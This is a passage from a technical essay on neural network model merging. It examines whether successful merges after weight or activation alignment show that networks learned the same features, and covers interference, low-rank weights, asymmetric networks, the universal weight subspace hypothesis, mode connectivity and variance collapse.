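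The problem is easier than weight matching in one respect, because the search can treat each layer separately. Reordering the next layer only shuffles the entries of the vectors in the formula, which doesn't change their length. The search needs no labels and only 1% of the training images. A second version uses no images and estimates the interference from the weights of neighbouring layers, as if there were no ReLU between them.

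The table shows test accuracy for the originals and for networks merged by averaging.

| Network and dataset | Originals | No reordering | Weight matching | Least interference, from weights | Least interference, from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, MNIST | 97.6% | 93.4% | 97.6% | 96.7% | 97.1% |
| Simple network, Fashion-MNIST | 87.9% | 72.5% | 82.9% | 85.5% | 85.1% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-10, standard width | 86.7% | 60.9% | 80.4% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
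| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10, 16 times as wide | 91.9% | 82.8% | 85.3% | 89.5% | 92.0% |
| VGG-11, CIFAR-100, twice as wide | 65.6% | 37.9% | 54.2% | 65.0% | 64.6% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100, 32 times as wide | 74.5% | 61.4% | 61.4% | 70.2% | 73.2% |

The VGG-11 result on CIFAR-10 is the strongest evidence against premise 3. Premise 1 holds in full because the network has its standard width, the method only reorders units, and the search never uses the loss. But the search was designed to keep the two networks' computations separate, and this worked better than pairing similar units. The merged network was slightly more accurate than the originals, as ensembles often are.

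Weight matching did best only on MNIST. Its results also depend heavily on training details, since Horoi and colleagues got just 55.4% with it for a VGG-11 of the same width on the same dataset. A different training recipe, such as one with weaker weight decay, might change the ranking.

Despite these results, the two VGG-11s may well represent many of the same properties, since both learned to classify the same photographs. But the merge would have worked without any such overlap, so its success isn't evidence of it.

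### Networks trained on different data

If a merge doesn't require common features, it should also work for networks that learned different tasks. Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai tested this by merging a simple network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) with another trained on pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). They also trained one classifier on the first five classes of CIFAR-10 and another on the other five. The two classifiers in each pair shared their output units, so in the merged CIFAR-10 classifier the first output stood for both aeroplanes and dogs.

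These merges add the weights instead of averaging them. If both conditions for LEWC hold, the merged network outputs the sum of the two networks' logits, without shrinking them. Adding also suits ResNets, whose skip connections carry a layer's input past the next few layers unchanged. Averaging weakens the signal that passes through the weights but not the one that skips them, while adding keeps both at full strength.

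The summed networks came close to the accuracy of a logit ensemble for all three kinds of pair. The ResNet-20s, at 16 times the standard width, reached 83.3% when summed, compared with 79.5% for their ensemble. For the digit and clothing networks, the cosine between the summed network's logits and the ensemble's was above 0.99. MuDSC-Align, which pairs units by a mix of weight and activation similarity, reached at most 65.3% on the same ResNet-20s. Weight matching gave lower accuracy than plain averaging for every kind of pair.

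The two halves of CIFAR-10 probably require some of the same features, such as edges and textures, so these pairs of networks are more closely related than the two in the four-unit example. But if merging worked because of shared features, weight matching should have done better than no matching. It did worse, presumably because it moved one network's active units onto the other's, as it did in the four-unit example.

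Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori (2026), in *Low-Rank Bias, Weight Decay, and Model Merging in Neural Networks*, show that some networks don't interfere with each other when merged, even without a search for a way to keep them separate. Training by gradient descent changes the first layer's weights only by adding multiples of the training inputs. These changes don't affect how the network responds to an input at right angles to all the training inputs. That leaves only the response from the random starting weights, which weight decay shrinks at every step.

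They turn this into a guarantee for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and fixed output weights. If x is an input from the first network's task, adding the second network's hidden weights changes the output for x by at most

‖W₀x‖(1 − ηγ)^t + ε/γ

where W₀ is the second network's starting weights, η the step size, γ the strength of weight decay, t the number of training steps, and ε the largest overlap (inner product) between x and any of the second network's training inputs. In their main experiments, η was 1, γ was 0.0001 and t was 100,000, so the first term shrinks to about 0.005% of its starting value. Without weight decay, it wouldn't shrink at all.

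Because of the second term, the guarantee is useful only when the inputs overlap very little. With the same settings and inputs of length 1, an overlap of 0.0001 allows the output to change by 1. Images of digits and clothes overlap far more than that, because their bright pixels are mostly in the same part of the picture. The guarantee therefore doesn't explain the merges of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST networks, which relied on a search for a suitable order.

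Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori then trained networks with two hidden layers, of 1,000 and 100 units, on artificial data. When the inputs for the two tasks were at right angles, the summed network's loss on both tasks came close to the original networks' loss after enough training, but a substantial gap remained when weight decay was too low. The summed network did poorly when both networks trained on what the researchers call the same task.

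The last result is weaker evidence against the argument from common features than it first appears. That argument predicts that networks with the same task should merge best, since they should have the most in common. But Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori describe the failures as cases where the inputs overlapped and the labels, or the rules that produced them, differed. No single network could fit two conflicting sets of labels for the same inputs. The experiment shows that summing fails when two networks respond to the same inputs in conflicting ways, but it provides little evidence about two networks that learned the same function.

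Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori also summed the weights without reordering any units. In an earlier version of the paper (2025), they contrast this with ordinary weight averaging, which they believe relies on the networks' weights being close together. Their own networks' weights are far apart, and they report that averaging them often works badly.

### Telling the two kinds of merge apart

A defender of the argument from merging can reply that these cases are recognisable. A merge that keeps two computations separate should look different inside the network from one that lines them up, so researchers could exclude the first kind and apply premise 3 to the rest.

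This reply is largely right. Ito and colleagues point out that the two explanations require the weights to meet incompatible conditions. If A and B have identical weights, commutativity, the condition Zhou and colleagues used to explain merges after alignment, holds exactly. But reciprocal orthogonality fails, because W_A h_B equals W_A h_A, which isn't zero in any working network. If the cross terms are zero instead, commutativity would require W_A h_A + W_B h_B to be zero as well.

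| Measurement | Computations line up | Computations stay separate |
|---|---|---|
| Cross terms, such as W_A h_B | Similar in size to the networks' own terms | Close to zero |
| Commutativity | Holds approximately | Fails |
| Strongly active units | Mostly the same in both networks | Mostly different |
| Size of activations in the averaged network | Roughly constant from layer to layer | Shrinks with each layer |
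| Direction of the logits | Close to the ensemble's | Close to the ensemble's |

The last row can be misleading. Logits that resemble the ensemble's are a sign of separate computations, but merges that satisfy Zhou and colleagues' conditions also produce them. The row above is less reliable in networks with normalisation layers. Ito and colleagues saw the activations shrink exponentially in their simple networks, but not in VGG-11 or ResNet-20, which have such layers.

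The first three measurements distinguish the two kinds of merge. In the very wide networks without reordering, commutativity failed badly in every layer except the first. Weight matching brought the same networks much closer to commutativity, and most of their strongly active units then coincided. So weight matching aligns computations even in networks that would merge without it.

In the previous section, a search that minimised the merged network's loss achieved low barriers without aligning the networks' strong directions. The search may have ordered the units so that the networks' computations stayed separate. This would also explain why networks B and C merged so badly after the search had fitted each of them to A. If B and C both avoid the units that A uses, they are likely to use the same units and interfere with each other. Measuring the cross terms would test this explanation.

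A real merge may also fall between the two columns, with a few directions lined up and the rest kept apart. Premise 3 would then be partly true, and the size of the cross terms in each layer would roughly show how much the merge depends on matching.

### Beyond small image classifiers

All the networks in these experiments are small by current standards, and most of the tasks are easy. The experiments by Ito and colleagues and by Ito, Chijiwa and Kumagai used image classifiers on datasets no harder than CIFAR-100, with three pairs of networks in each setting. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori's proofs cover networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and deeper networks that are entirely linear. None of these studies merged transformers.

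One of the necessary conditions may hold in language models. Kuzborskij and Abbasi Yadkori measured the stable rank of the weight matrices in six pretrained models, the largest with about 6 billion parameters. They define stable rank as the overall size of a matrix divided by its largest singular value, so it is close to 1 if a single direction dominates. The stable rank was generally far below the number of dimensions. In *Weight Decay Induces Low-Rank Attention Layers*, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) found that weight decay lowers the rank of the products of attention matrices, but that this can make language models worse. They also found advantages in treating weight decay in the attention layers separately, so developers have a reason to avoid the conditions that this kind of merge needs.

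Attention could still mix the two networks' computations even if all the cross terms vanished. A merged attention head would add A's query-key scores to B's before turning them into a single attention pattern, which both networks would have to use. The computations would stay separate only if each head were idle in one of the two networks.

Low rank also isn't enough if both networks use the same directions. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (2026) measured this overlap for models fine-tuned on different tasks from one checkpoint, by comparing the input directions that each task's changes affect most. The overlap is 1 if two tasks use the same directions and 0 if their directions are at right angles. It averaged 0.18 and was never below 0.13. *Towards Continual Learning* (2026) found that fine-tuned language models interfere strongly when their changes are added together,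 and that each additional model increases the interference. Copies of one checkpoint start with the same units in use, so they are more likely to use overlapping directions than networks with independent starting weights.

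## Whether symmetry and low dimension explain the match

Two networks could match after alignment because the search has enough freedom to produce a match, or because the weights and data are low-dimensional. Both possibilities are objections to premise 4, that the match reflects what the networks learned.

### How good a match chance can produce

Suppose two layers each have 512 units, and each unit has 1,024 random weights. The cosine between the weight vectors of two units, one from each layer, is typically about 0.03 in size. But each unit in one layer has 512 candidates in the other, and the best of them has a cosine of about 0.1. Matching therefore finds some similarity even between untrained layers.

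Chance matches get worse as units get more weights. A VGG-11 at 4 times its standard width has layers of 2,048 units, and each unit has about 37,000 weights. The best match for a unit among 2,048 random candidates has a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. Ito and colleagues' weight matching reached roughly 0.13 over a whole network of this kind, so reordering random weights probably doesn't explain their result.

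Random units match more closely when their weights vary in fewer dimensions. If the weights of all 512 units vary in only 10 dimensions, the same 10 in both networks, a unit's best candidate match in the other network has a cosine of about 0.8, even though the units are still random within those dimensions.

Two networks can easily end up with the same few dimensions. First-layer updates are sums of training inputs, so the first-layer weights of two networks trained on the same images change in the same directions, whatever the labels. Activations can also be similar because the inputs vary in only a few dimensions. If a set of images differed only in brightness, every unit that responded to them would rise or fall with brightness, and activation matching would find very high correlations between almost any two networks.

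### What each symmetry leaves open

The more ways a method can rewrite a network, the less a match can identify.

| Allowed rewriting | What it preserves | What a match can identify |
|---|---|---|
| Reordering | Each unit's activation | Individual units |
| Reordering and sign flips | The size of each coordinate | Individual coordinates, up to sign |
| Rotation | Lengths, and angles between directions | A subspace and the arrangement of directions in it |
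| Any invertible map | Which properties a weighted sum can recover | A subspace |

Rotation matters most for transformers because the residual stream allows it. Suppose network A stores one property along the direction (1, 0) and another along (0, 1), while B stores them along (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). One rotation lines up both pairs. It also lines up A's direction (0.71, 0.71) with B's direction (−0.14, 0.99), and matches every other direction in A's plane with one in B's. The merge works equally well for all of them, so we can't use it to tell that (1, 0) is a feature and (0.71, 0.71) is only a mixture of two. Researchers need other evidence for that, such as how the model's behaviour changes when they intervene on one direction.

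A rotation still can't make every pair of networks agree. If B stored the two properties at an angle of 60 degrees to each other, no rotation could line up both with A's. Theus and colleagues' rotation also has less than a hundredth as many adjustable numbers as there are weights in the layers of a standard GPT-2 of that size (about 19 million), and the same rotation has to work for all those weights. It may not need to work equally well for all of them, though, if the loss depends mostly on a few directions.

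### Networks whose units can't swap places

One way to rule out a lucky search is to use networks that don't need one. In *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024) designed networks that have no permutation symmetry.

In their W-asymmetric networks, some of each unit's weights are random constants that training never changes, and each unit has its own pattern of fixed weights. The layer's weight matrix is

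M ⊙ W + (1 − M) ⊙ F

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry, W holds the trainable weights, F holds the fixed ones, and M is 1 where a weight is trainable and 0 where it is fixed. Two units can't swap places because their fixed weights would have to move with them. In a second design, the σ-asymmetric network, all the weights are trainable but the nonlinear function mixes the units through a fixed random matrix.

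Lim and colleagues trained pairs of networks with the same fixed weights but different starting values for the trainable ones, then averaged each pair without aligning the networks first. They tested simple networks on MNIST, ResNets at 8 times the standard width on CIFAR-10, and networks for graph data. The W-asymmetric networks merged better than ordinary networks aligned with Git Re-Basin, in some cases perfectly. The σ-asymmetric networks merged better than unaligned ordinary networks but worse than aligned ones.

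These merges used no search, so a lucky search can't explain them. However, the two networks in each pair share random weights that stay fixed during training. Lim and colleagues found that the method worked well only when these fixed weights were much larger than the trained ones. In their example, the fixed weights have a standard deviation of 1 and the trained weights about 0.03. The networks may therefore match because of the weights they share, with learning adding little.

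### Symmetry that survives on the data

*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues, 2026) explains why the fixed weights have to be so large. A neuron is identifiable if separate training runs give it the same feature. Identifiability depends on which functions each neuron can compute on the inputs it actually receives. The paper calls this set of functions the neuron's effective function class.

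Two neurons with different fixed weights may still be able to compute the same set of functions on the data. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness, and one neuron can't use the first pixel while another can't use the second. Each neuron can still compute anything the other can. Real images and hidden activations contain many such correlations, so a symmetry broken in the weights can remain intact on the data.

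Even when both neurons can compute a function, one may need much larger weights. Bürgin and colleagues define the realisation cost of a function for a neuron as the smallest norm (overall size) of trainable weights with which the neuron can compute it. Weight decay favours small weights, and gradient descent tends to favour them even without it, so the neuron that can compute a feature with smaller weights should usually be the one that learns it.

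Their two-neuron example has four inputs that depend on only two quantities, s and t:

(s, εs, t, εt)

where ε is a number between 0 and 1. Neuron 1 can use only the first and fourth inputs, so it receives s and εt. Neuron 2 can use only the second and third, so it receives εs and t. There are no fixed weights apart from the zeros on the inputs that a neuron can't use.

With ε = 0.1, neuron 1 can respond to s with a weight of 1, but needs a weight of 10 to respond equally strongly to t. The reverse is true for neuron 2. Their squared weights add up to 2 if neuron 1 represents s and neuron 2 represents t, but to 200 if they swap. Training should therefore give the same assignment in every run. With ε = 0, the swap is impossible. With ε = 1, the total is 2 for both assignments, so which one results depends on the random starting weights, even though the neurons are still wired differently.

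For a neuron with fixed weights, the general formula is

cost = √((a − v)ᵀ S⁻¹ (a − v))

Here a gives the function's coefficients on the directions in which the inputs vary, v is what the neuron's fixed weights already compute, and S describes how far trainable weights of a given size can move the neuron in each direction. A function needs large trainable weights if it is far from v or lies in a direction in which those weights can barely move the neuron. Large fixed weights put the neurons' starting points far apart, so swaps need large trainable weights too.

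Their main experiment tests this on eight pairs of simple networks trained on MNIST and eight pairs of ResNets trained on CIFAR-10. When the fixed weights were all zero, the W-asymmetric simple networks had a high barrier without alignment, even though the design rules out permutation symmetry. Aligning them lowered the barrier about as much as it does for ordinary networks. When the fixed weights had a standard deviation of 1, the simple networks merged without alignment. The ResNets, whose fixed weights had a standard deviation of 2, merged without alignment only to some degree.

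Bürgin and colleagues then varied the number of dimensions in artificial data, using a layer of 64 neurons with large fixed weights. Their theory guarantees a minimum gap between the neurons' starting points proportional to √k · m^(−2/k), where k is the number of dimensions in which the data vary and m is the number of neurons. The table compares this quantity with the accuracy lost at the midpoint between two networks, averaged over two pairs.

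| Dimensions of the data | √k · m^(−2/k) | Accuracy lost without alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 | 46.4 points |
| 8 | 1.0 | 15.7 points |
| 32 | 4.4 | 6.1 points |

With two dimensions, the 64 neurons are so crowded that many can be swapped with almost no effect. This supports the low-dimension objection for individual units. When data vary in few dimensions, a unit has many near-equivalents, so its partner in another network is partly arbitrary. That may also be why Horoi and colleagues found that a unit's partner often depended on the route used for matching.

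### When networks merge with no alignment

Bürgin and colleagues also prove that networks with large fixed weights should merge. Let β be the size of each neuron's trained contribution relative to its fixed one. For a ReLU layer with normally distributed inputs, the merged layer's activations differ from the average of the two layers' activations by at most an amount proportional to β^(3/2). ReLU bends only at zero. If the fixed weights mostly determine whether a neuron's input is above or below zero, the same neurons are active in both networks. Zhou and colleagues' networks met a similar condition after alignment.

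The same large fixed weights limit what the networks can learn. Bürgin and colleagues prove that, if the trained part is small enough, a network with one hidden layer stays close to a network with random features. The trained network then can't approximate some functions that a single ReLU neuron computes, unless the layer or its output weights are exponentially large.

They also measured how well the neurons' activations correlated between two networks. When the fixed weights were large, the neurons' original order gave nearly as high a correlation as the best order, and random orders gave much lower ones. This held at every stage of training. A match that is present from early on probably comes from the fixed weights, so merging asymmetric networks is poor evidence for premise 4, even though it needs no search for the best order.

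### The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, December 2025) makes a much broader claim about low dimension. It proposes that networks with the same architecture converge to the same small set of weight directions in each layer, largely regardless of their starting weights or training data. If this is right, low dimension could explain, without reference to particular features, why weights match across networks.

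They analysed more than 1,200 models, most of them downloaded from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. For each layer, the method works as follows:

1. Stack the layer's weights from all the models.
2. Subtract an average, computed for each weight position across the models and the units.
3. Find the singular vectors of the stack, and keep the fewest that capture a chosen share of the variance.
4. Replace each model's weights with their projection onto these directions, and test whether the model still works.

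For 500 LoRA adapters trained on different tasks, 16 or fewer directions per layer captured most of the variance. When Kaushik and colleagues kept only 16 directions per layer for about 500 Vision Transformers, average accuracy fell from 94.4% to 94.1% for models used to define the directions, and from 91.3% to 87.8% for five others.

For premise 4, the important question is which of these models started from the same checkpoint.

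| Models | Number | Same starting checkpoint? |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters for Mistral-7B, a language model | 500 | Yes |
| Vision Transformers | About 500 | Disputed |
| Llama-3-8B | 50 | Yes |
| GPT-2 | 177 | Probably, as many belong to one series |
| Flan-T5, a language model | 8 | Yes |
| ResNet-50 | 9 | No |
| StyleGAN2, an image generator | 20 | A few are fine-tuned |
| Geometry Distributions, a generator of 3D shapes | 20 | No |

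Kaushik and colleagues say the Vision Transformers started from varied weights. The commenter modeless disagreed in lukeplato's Hacker News thread on *The universal weight subspace hypothesis* (2025). Modeless wrote that the 500 models are fine-tuned copies of one base model and that the subspace is universal only to that model. The commenter offered no analysis, but the point clearly applies to the adapters and the Llama models.

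Copies of one checkpoint would look alike under this method even if they had nothing else in common. Step 2 averages over units as well as models, so subtracting that average doesn't remove the checkpoint's own weight matrix. Given 500 identical copies of a matrix, the method would return that matrix's strong directions, each capturing the same share of the variance as in a single copy. Fine-tuned models come close to this case. *CERSA* (2026) compared the leading singular vectors of attention matrices before and after fine-tuning and found a subspace similarity above 99.5% on every task it tested.

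Kaushik and colleagues plot the models against a reference line for independent subspaces, which shows what to expect if each model learned its own directions. That baseline is too easy to beat when the models are fine-tuned copies of the same base model. A better baseline would be the spectrum of the base model alone, or of copies of it with random changes as large as those from fine-tuning.

The adapters are a fairer test because they contain only the changes from fine-tuning. Kaushik and colleagues built the subspace from increasing numbers of adapters and used it to reconstruct adapters for nine other tasks. The reconstructed adapters' average text-overlap score rose from 55.8 when the subspace was built from 50 adapters to 72.3 with 450, close to the original adapters' 73.7. If the common directions were inherited from the starting point, 50 adapters should have been enough to find them.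 The result suggests that fine-tuning on different tasks reuses directions, at least from one checkpoint.

The starting values of adapters can still affect such comparisons. *What Should Federated LoRA Share?* (2026) compared adapters for GPT-2 that started from shared or independent values. The adapters' subspaces differed more by task than by subject area when the starting values were independent, but this reversed with shared values when the comparison included all four directions of each adapter.

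### Networks trained from scratch

The nine ResNet-50s are a better test of the hypothesis, since they started from different random weights and learned from different datasets, including photographs, medical scans, faces and digits. Kaushik and colleagues reconstructed each model using directions from the other eight. The original models averaged 81.0% accuracy on five datasets. The reconstructed models reached 56.7% when the directions captured 60% of the variance, 77.9% at 80%, and 80.9% at 95%.

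However, these directions describe much less than a layer's full weights. A convolutional layer connects each pair of channels (its equivalent of units) by a small grid of weights called a kernel, usually 3 by 3. Kaushik and colleagues fitted the directions to single kernels, and a 3-by-3 kernel has only nine dimensions.

The result is still better than chance. ResNet-50 has about 1.26 million kernels of this size, and the 80% setting stores about 2.1 million numbers per model, so it keeps fewer than two of the nine directions on average. With independent random weights, each direction would capture a ninth of the variance, so reaching 80% would take eight. Training on very different images therefore seems to produce kernels with similar spatial patterns.

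But these patterns don't show which channels a kernel connects, and a deep layer's features depend heavily on those connections. Reordering the channels only reorders the kernels in the stack, so the common directions stay the same. The method avoids the permutation problem here by ignoring which channels each kernel connects.

Permutation symmetry makes the hypothesis hard to believe for full weight matrices unless the networks' units are aligned first. Separately trained networks have their units in different orders, so their raw weights shouldn't lie in one small subspace even if the networks learned exactly the same features.

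The Geometry Distributions models are the main test on full matrices trained from scratch. Each of the 20 models learned a single shape, and Kaushik and colleagues kept enough directions to capture 95% of the variance. The average distance between the generated shape and the true one rose from 0.051 to 0.087, with large differences between models. Some number of directions will always capture 95% of the variance, so the number kept is best compared with the number that random matrices would need.

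Kaushik and colleagues include theorems about estimating a common subspace, but they say these don't prove that networks have one. *Position* (2026), which argues for training AI models to generate network weights, also describes the evidence as preliminary. For now, the hypothesis isn't a strong reason to think any two independently trained networks would match.

### Controls for chance matches

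A fair baseline should have the same sizes and the same freedom as the real comparison. For example, *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* reports an average overlap of 0.18 between the directions that different fine-tuning tasks use. Random subspaces of the same size would overlap by 0.018, so the tasks overlap about ten times as much as chance predicts.

For merging, the baseline also has to include the search for the best neuron order. Bürgin and colleagues' random orders show that the order matters, but the best of many orders will always match better than a random one. A stronger control runs the same search on untrained networks and records how similar it can make them. The loss barrier can't measure this, because two untrained classifiers perform at chance and so does their average. Researchers would have to compare trained and untrained networks on the similarity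 of their weights or activations, or on a score such as Ito and colleagues' R.

Ainsworth and colleagues provide indirect evidence on this control. They found that matching works less well on barely trained networks than on trained ones, which suggests that the freedom to reorder units isn't enough on its own to explain the match.

*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) combines a random baseline with a check across training. In a small transformer, the direction for unfamiliar tasks was nearly at right angles to the subspace for familiar ones. A random direction in 128 dimensions would be too, so the angle alone was not evidence that training had produced it. But the angle changed during training, which would not have happened if it came from the random starting weights. Measuring R after matching at several points in training would provide the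 same check.

Adding a third network is a good way to test whether a match came from a lucky search. If networks B and C each match A by chance with a cosine of 0.1, the expected cosine between B and C is only about 0.01. In Ito and colleagues' experiment, B and C still merged fairly well after each was matched to A by weight matching, which is strong evidence against a lucky search. The test is much weaker at ruling out low dimension as the explanation. If the weights of all three networks lie in the same 10 dimensions and chance matches reach a cosine of 0.8, the expected cosine between B and C is still about 0.64.

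Held-out data can show whether an alignment merely fits the examples used to find it. Weight matching avoids this problem because it uses no data. Methods that train the alignment are more likely to overfit, and Li and Shen's merged language models did much worse than the originals on tasks unlike the text used to align them.

Testing whether low dimension explains the match requires different controls. One is to replace each of a network's weight matrices with a random matrix that has the same singular values, then run the matching again. If the match is just as good, the low rank of the weights explains it. The random matrices could also keep the original input directions, because both networks were trained on the same images.

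Another test is to train both networks on the same images with shuffled labels, using a different shuffle for each. They can memorise their labels, but they have no common task to learn. If they matched as well as normally trained networks, the match would reflect the images and the architecture. The networks might still share features such as edges, but the match couldn't be evidence that they had learned the same way to tell the classes apart. Ainsworth et al. and Ito et al. trained on the correct labels, so their merges can't show whether the match comes from a shared way of telling the classes apart or only from the images and the architecture.

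## What a failed merge shows

A failed merge between two networks that haven't been aligned doesn't show that they learned different features, since a network can fail to average with a copy of itself whose neurons have been reordered. It is more tempting to infer different features when a barrier remains after alignment.

### Networks that rely on different cues

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues developed this inference furthest in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022). They argue that if two networks can't be linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries, the networks must use different mechanisms to make their predictions. For example, one image classifier might recognise animals by their shape and another by the background.

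One definition of a mechanism assumes that independent variables, such as shape and background, generate each image. An intervention changes only one variable, for instance by placing the same animal in front of a random background. A network is invariant to an intervention if the intervention doesn't raise its loss. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to exactly the same interventions.

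This definition of mechanism covers what a network's output depends on, not what its hidden layers represent. The hidden layers can represent the background even if the output doesn't depend on it. Two networks could therefore represent the same properties but differ in mechanism. Even if barriers occurred exactly when mechanisms differed, a barrier wouldn't show that the networks' features differ.

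To train networks with different mechanisms, Lubana and colleagues added a small box to CIFAR-10 images, whose position depended on the class. Networks learn to use such a box because it is easier to recognise than the object. They trained VGG-13 and ResNet-18 classifiers with and without the boxes. Moving the boxes at random sharply lowered the accuracy of the networks trained with boxes, but not of those trained without them. The straight line between the weights of the two kinds of network crossed a loss barrier, even after activation matching. There was no barrier along a curved path defined using a third set of weights, which were trained to keep the loss along the path low.

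Lubana and colleagues then took networks trained on images with boxes and fine-tuned them on images without boxes. At small and medium learning rates, the fine-tuned network usually stayed linearly connected to the original and still relied on the box. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared between the two networks, and the fine-tuned one stopped relying on the box. If the box had predicted the class perfectly in the original training, a barrier appeared even at a small learning rate. They explain that such a network had learned nothing about the objects that fine-tuning could reuse.

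In a third experiment, they created the barrier on purpose. Their method fine-tunes a network on 2,500 images without boxes and adds two penalties. The barrier penalty raises the loss at points between the original weights and the new ones. The invariance penalty brings each class's average representation with boxes and its average without boxes closer together. The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy when 70% of the original training images had boxes.

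| Fine-tuning method | No box | Correct box | Box moved at random | Object swapped, box kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, medium learning rate | 75.8% | 98.6% | 27.7% | 78.6% |
| Both penalties | 73.2% | 69.2% | 72.3% | 8.6% |
| Invariance penalty only | 75.9% | 90% | 72.1% | 18.6% |
| Barrier penalty only | 72.9% | 65.2% | 71.3% | 8.3% |

A network that ignores the box should have similar accuracy in the first three columns and about 10% in the last, which is the accuracy of guessing. The network trained with the barrier penalty alone came close to this. But in a similar test, where the cue was a picture of clothing attached to each image, the barrier penalty alone produced a network with 75% accuracy without the cue and 28% with the correct cue, so it had learned to answer against the cue. Forcing a barrier changed the mechanism in both tests, but in the second it did not change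 it in the intended way.

### The conjecture and its converse

Lubana and colleagues present the link as demonstrated in their abstract, but as a conjecture in the paper itself. They conjecture that a barrier implies different mechanisms, or equivalently, that networks with the same mechanisms can always be connected. The experiment with and without boxes tests the converse, because it starts with networks that have different mechanisms and finds a barrier between them.

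Their theorem also proves the converse. It covers networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and fixed, equal output weights. The loss can stay at zero along the line between two such networks only if their matched units are active for the same inputs. If one network uses an attribute that a single boundary separates and the other uses an attribute that needs several boundaries, their units are active on different shares of the inputs, so no reordering can match them. Mechanisms that differ in complexity therefore cause a barrier, but the theorem doesn't rule out other causes.

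One of their smaller experiments does test the conjecture in the right direction. They trained two networks from different seeds on artificial data in which only a complex attribute predicted the label. The two networks could be connected after reordering, as the conjecture predicts. Each had a single hidden layer of 512 units, so this doesn't tell us much about deep networks.

Networks that break the rule are easy to construct. Network C, from the discussion of what "the same features" can mean, has one active hidden unit, ReLU(x + 5), and subtracts 5 from its activation. Network D has one active hidden unit, ReLU(5 − x), and subtracts its activation from 5. Both output x for inputs between −2 and 2, so they are invariant to the same interventions. Their hidden layers also carry the same information, since C's active unit rises linearly with x and D's falls linearly.

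Each network also has an unused second unit, so there are two ways to match the units between networks. Pairing the active units with each other makes the weights cancel, and the averaged network outputs 0. Pairing each active unit with an unused one gives an output of x/2. With inputs whose squares average 1, the barrier is 1 in the first case and 0.25 in the second. Neither pairing removes the barrier, even though the two networks compute the same function and their hidden layers carry the same information.

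Ainsworth and colleagues also use a pair of tiny networks to show that some good solutions can't be connected by any reordering. They conclude that linear mode connectivity must come from how networks are trained, not from the architecture alone. They stress that their example doesn't contradict Entezari and colleagues' conjecture, which covers only solutions found by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method. Networks C and D don't refute Lubana and colleagues' conjecture either, because that work focuses on SGD solutions too. But that conjecture can't follow from the definition of mechanistic similarity without some additional fact about training.

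### Text classifiers that fall into groups

In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) found barriers between networks with different strategies without planting any cues. They studied copies of the language model BERT that had been fine-tuned on the same task with different random seeds. The seed determined only the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the final classification layer.

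In one task, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. One shortcut is to answer yes whenever the two sentences contain the same words. This gives the wrong answer for "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". The copies performed similarly on ordinary test sentences but very differently on HANS, a test set designed to detect such shortcuts.

Juneja and colleagues compared the five copies that did best on the word-overlap part of HANS with the five that did worst. Copies within each group were well connected, but there tended to be a barrier between the groups. The researchers measured the loss on ordinary sentences, so the barrier wasn't simply a result of testing on HANS.

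They then grouped a larger set of copies by the convexity gap, which is the largest barrier on any part of the line between two models. A model's group predicted its HANS accuracy much better than the sharpness of the loss around it did. Models in the smaller group treated sentences as unordered collections of words. Those in the larger group were sensitive to sentence structure, but often used a different shortcut, such as accepting any phrase that forms a grammatical unit of the first sentence. Models that detect duplicate questions also fell into groups with different strategies. The groups stayed separate with longer training. Models near the boundary sometimes drifted to the larger group, but those near the centre of either group moved closer to it.

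All the copies started from one BERT checkpoint, so a successful merge is weak evidence of common features. Their units should also still be in the same order, which makes a failed merge stronger evidence of a difference. Juneja and colleagues checked the order by running Ainsworth and colleagues' matching method within each attention head, and the method left it unchanged. They acknowledge that a better order could still exist.

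The groups also differed somewhat in accuracy on ordinary sentences, so strategy may not be the only difference behind the barrier. The barrier is still good evidence that the copies use different strategies, but not that they have different features, because they inherited the same features from BERT and may differ mainly in which ones they use.

### Signals that fade in the merged network

A modest mismatch can make a merge fail completely just because the network is deep. In *REPAIR*, Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues (2022) compared how much each unit's activation varies across inputs in merged and original networks. Even after alignment, this variance shrank from layer to layer in the merged network. In a simple 35-layer network, it was almost zero by the end, so the last layers produced nearly the same activations for every input. Jordan and colleagues call this variance collapse.

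They explain it with a short calculation. In the first layer, the sum that reaches a merged unit is the average of the sums that reach the two matched units, X₁ and X₂. If both have variance V and their correlation is r, the variance of the average is

Var((X₁ + X₂)/2) = ½(1 + r)V

If two aligned units have equal variance and correlation r, averaging them keeps a fraction (1 + r)/2 of that variance, so none is lost when r = 1. Jordan and colleagues typically found a correlation of about 0.4, which leaves 70% of the variance. If every layer kept 70% of the variance it received, only about 3% would remain after ten layers. The formula is exact only for the first layer, but the measured variance does fall with depth.

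The correlation of 0.4 is itself evidence that the units match imperfectly. But the size of the resulting failure depends on how many layers the signal passes through, and much of it can be reversed. Jordan and colleagues' correction, REPAIR, works as follows:

1. Run both originals on training data and record the mean and standard deviation of each channel.
2. Set targets for the merged network's channels by averaging these values over the two originals.
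3. Run the merged network on about 5,000 training examples, and rescale and shift each channel to meet its targets.
4. Build the rescaling into the merged network's weights.

The method uses no labels and can't mix channels, so it can't create a match between units that the alignment missed. The table shows accuracy at the midpoint between two aligned networks.

| Network and dataset | Before REPAIR | After REPAIR |
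|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet-20 with BatchNorm, 8 times as wide, CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
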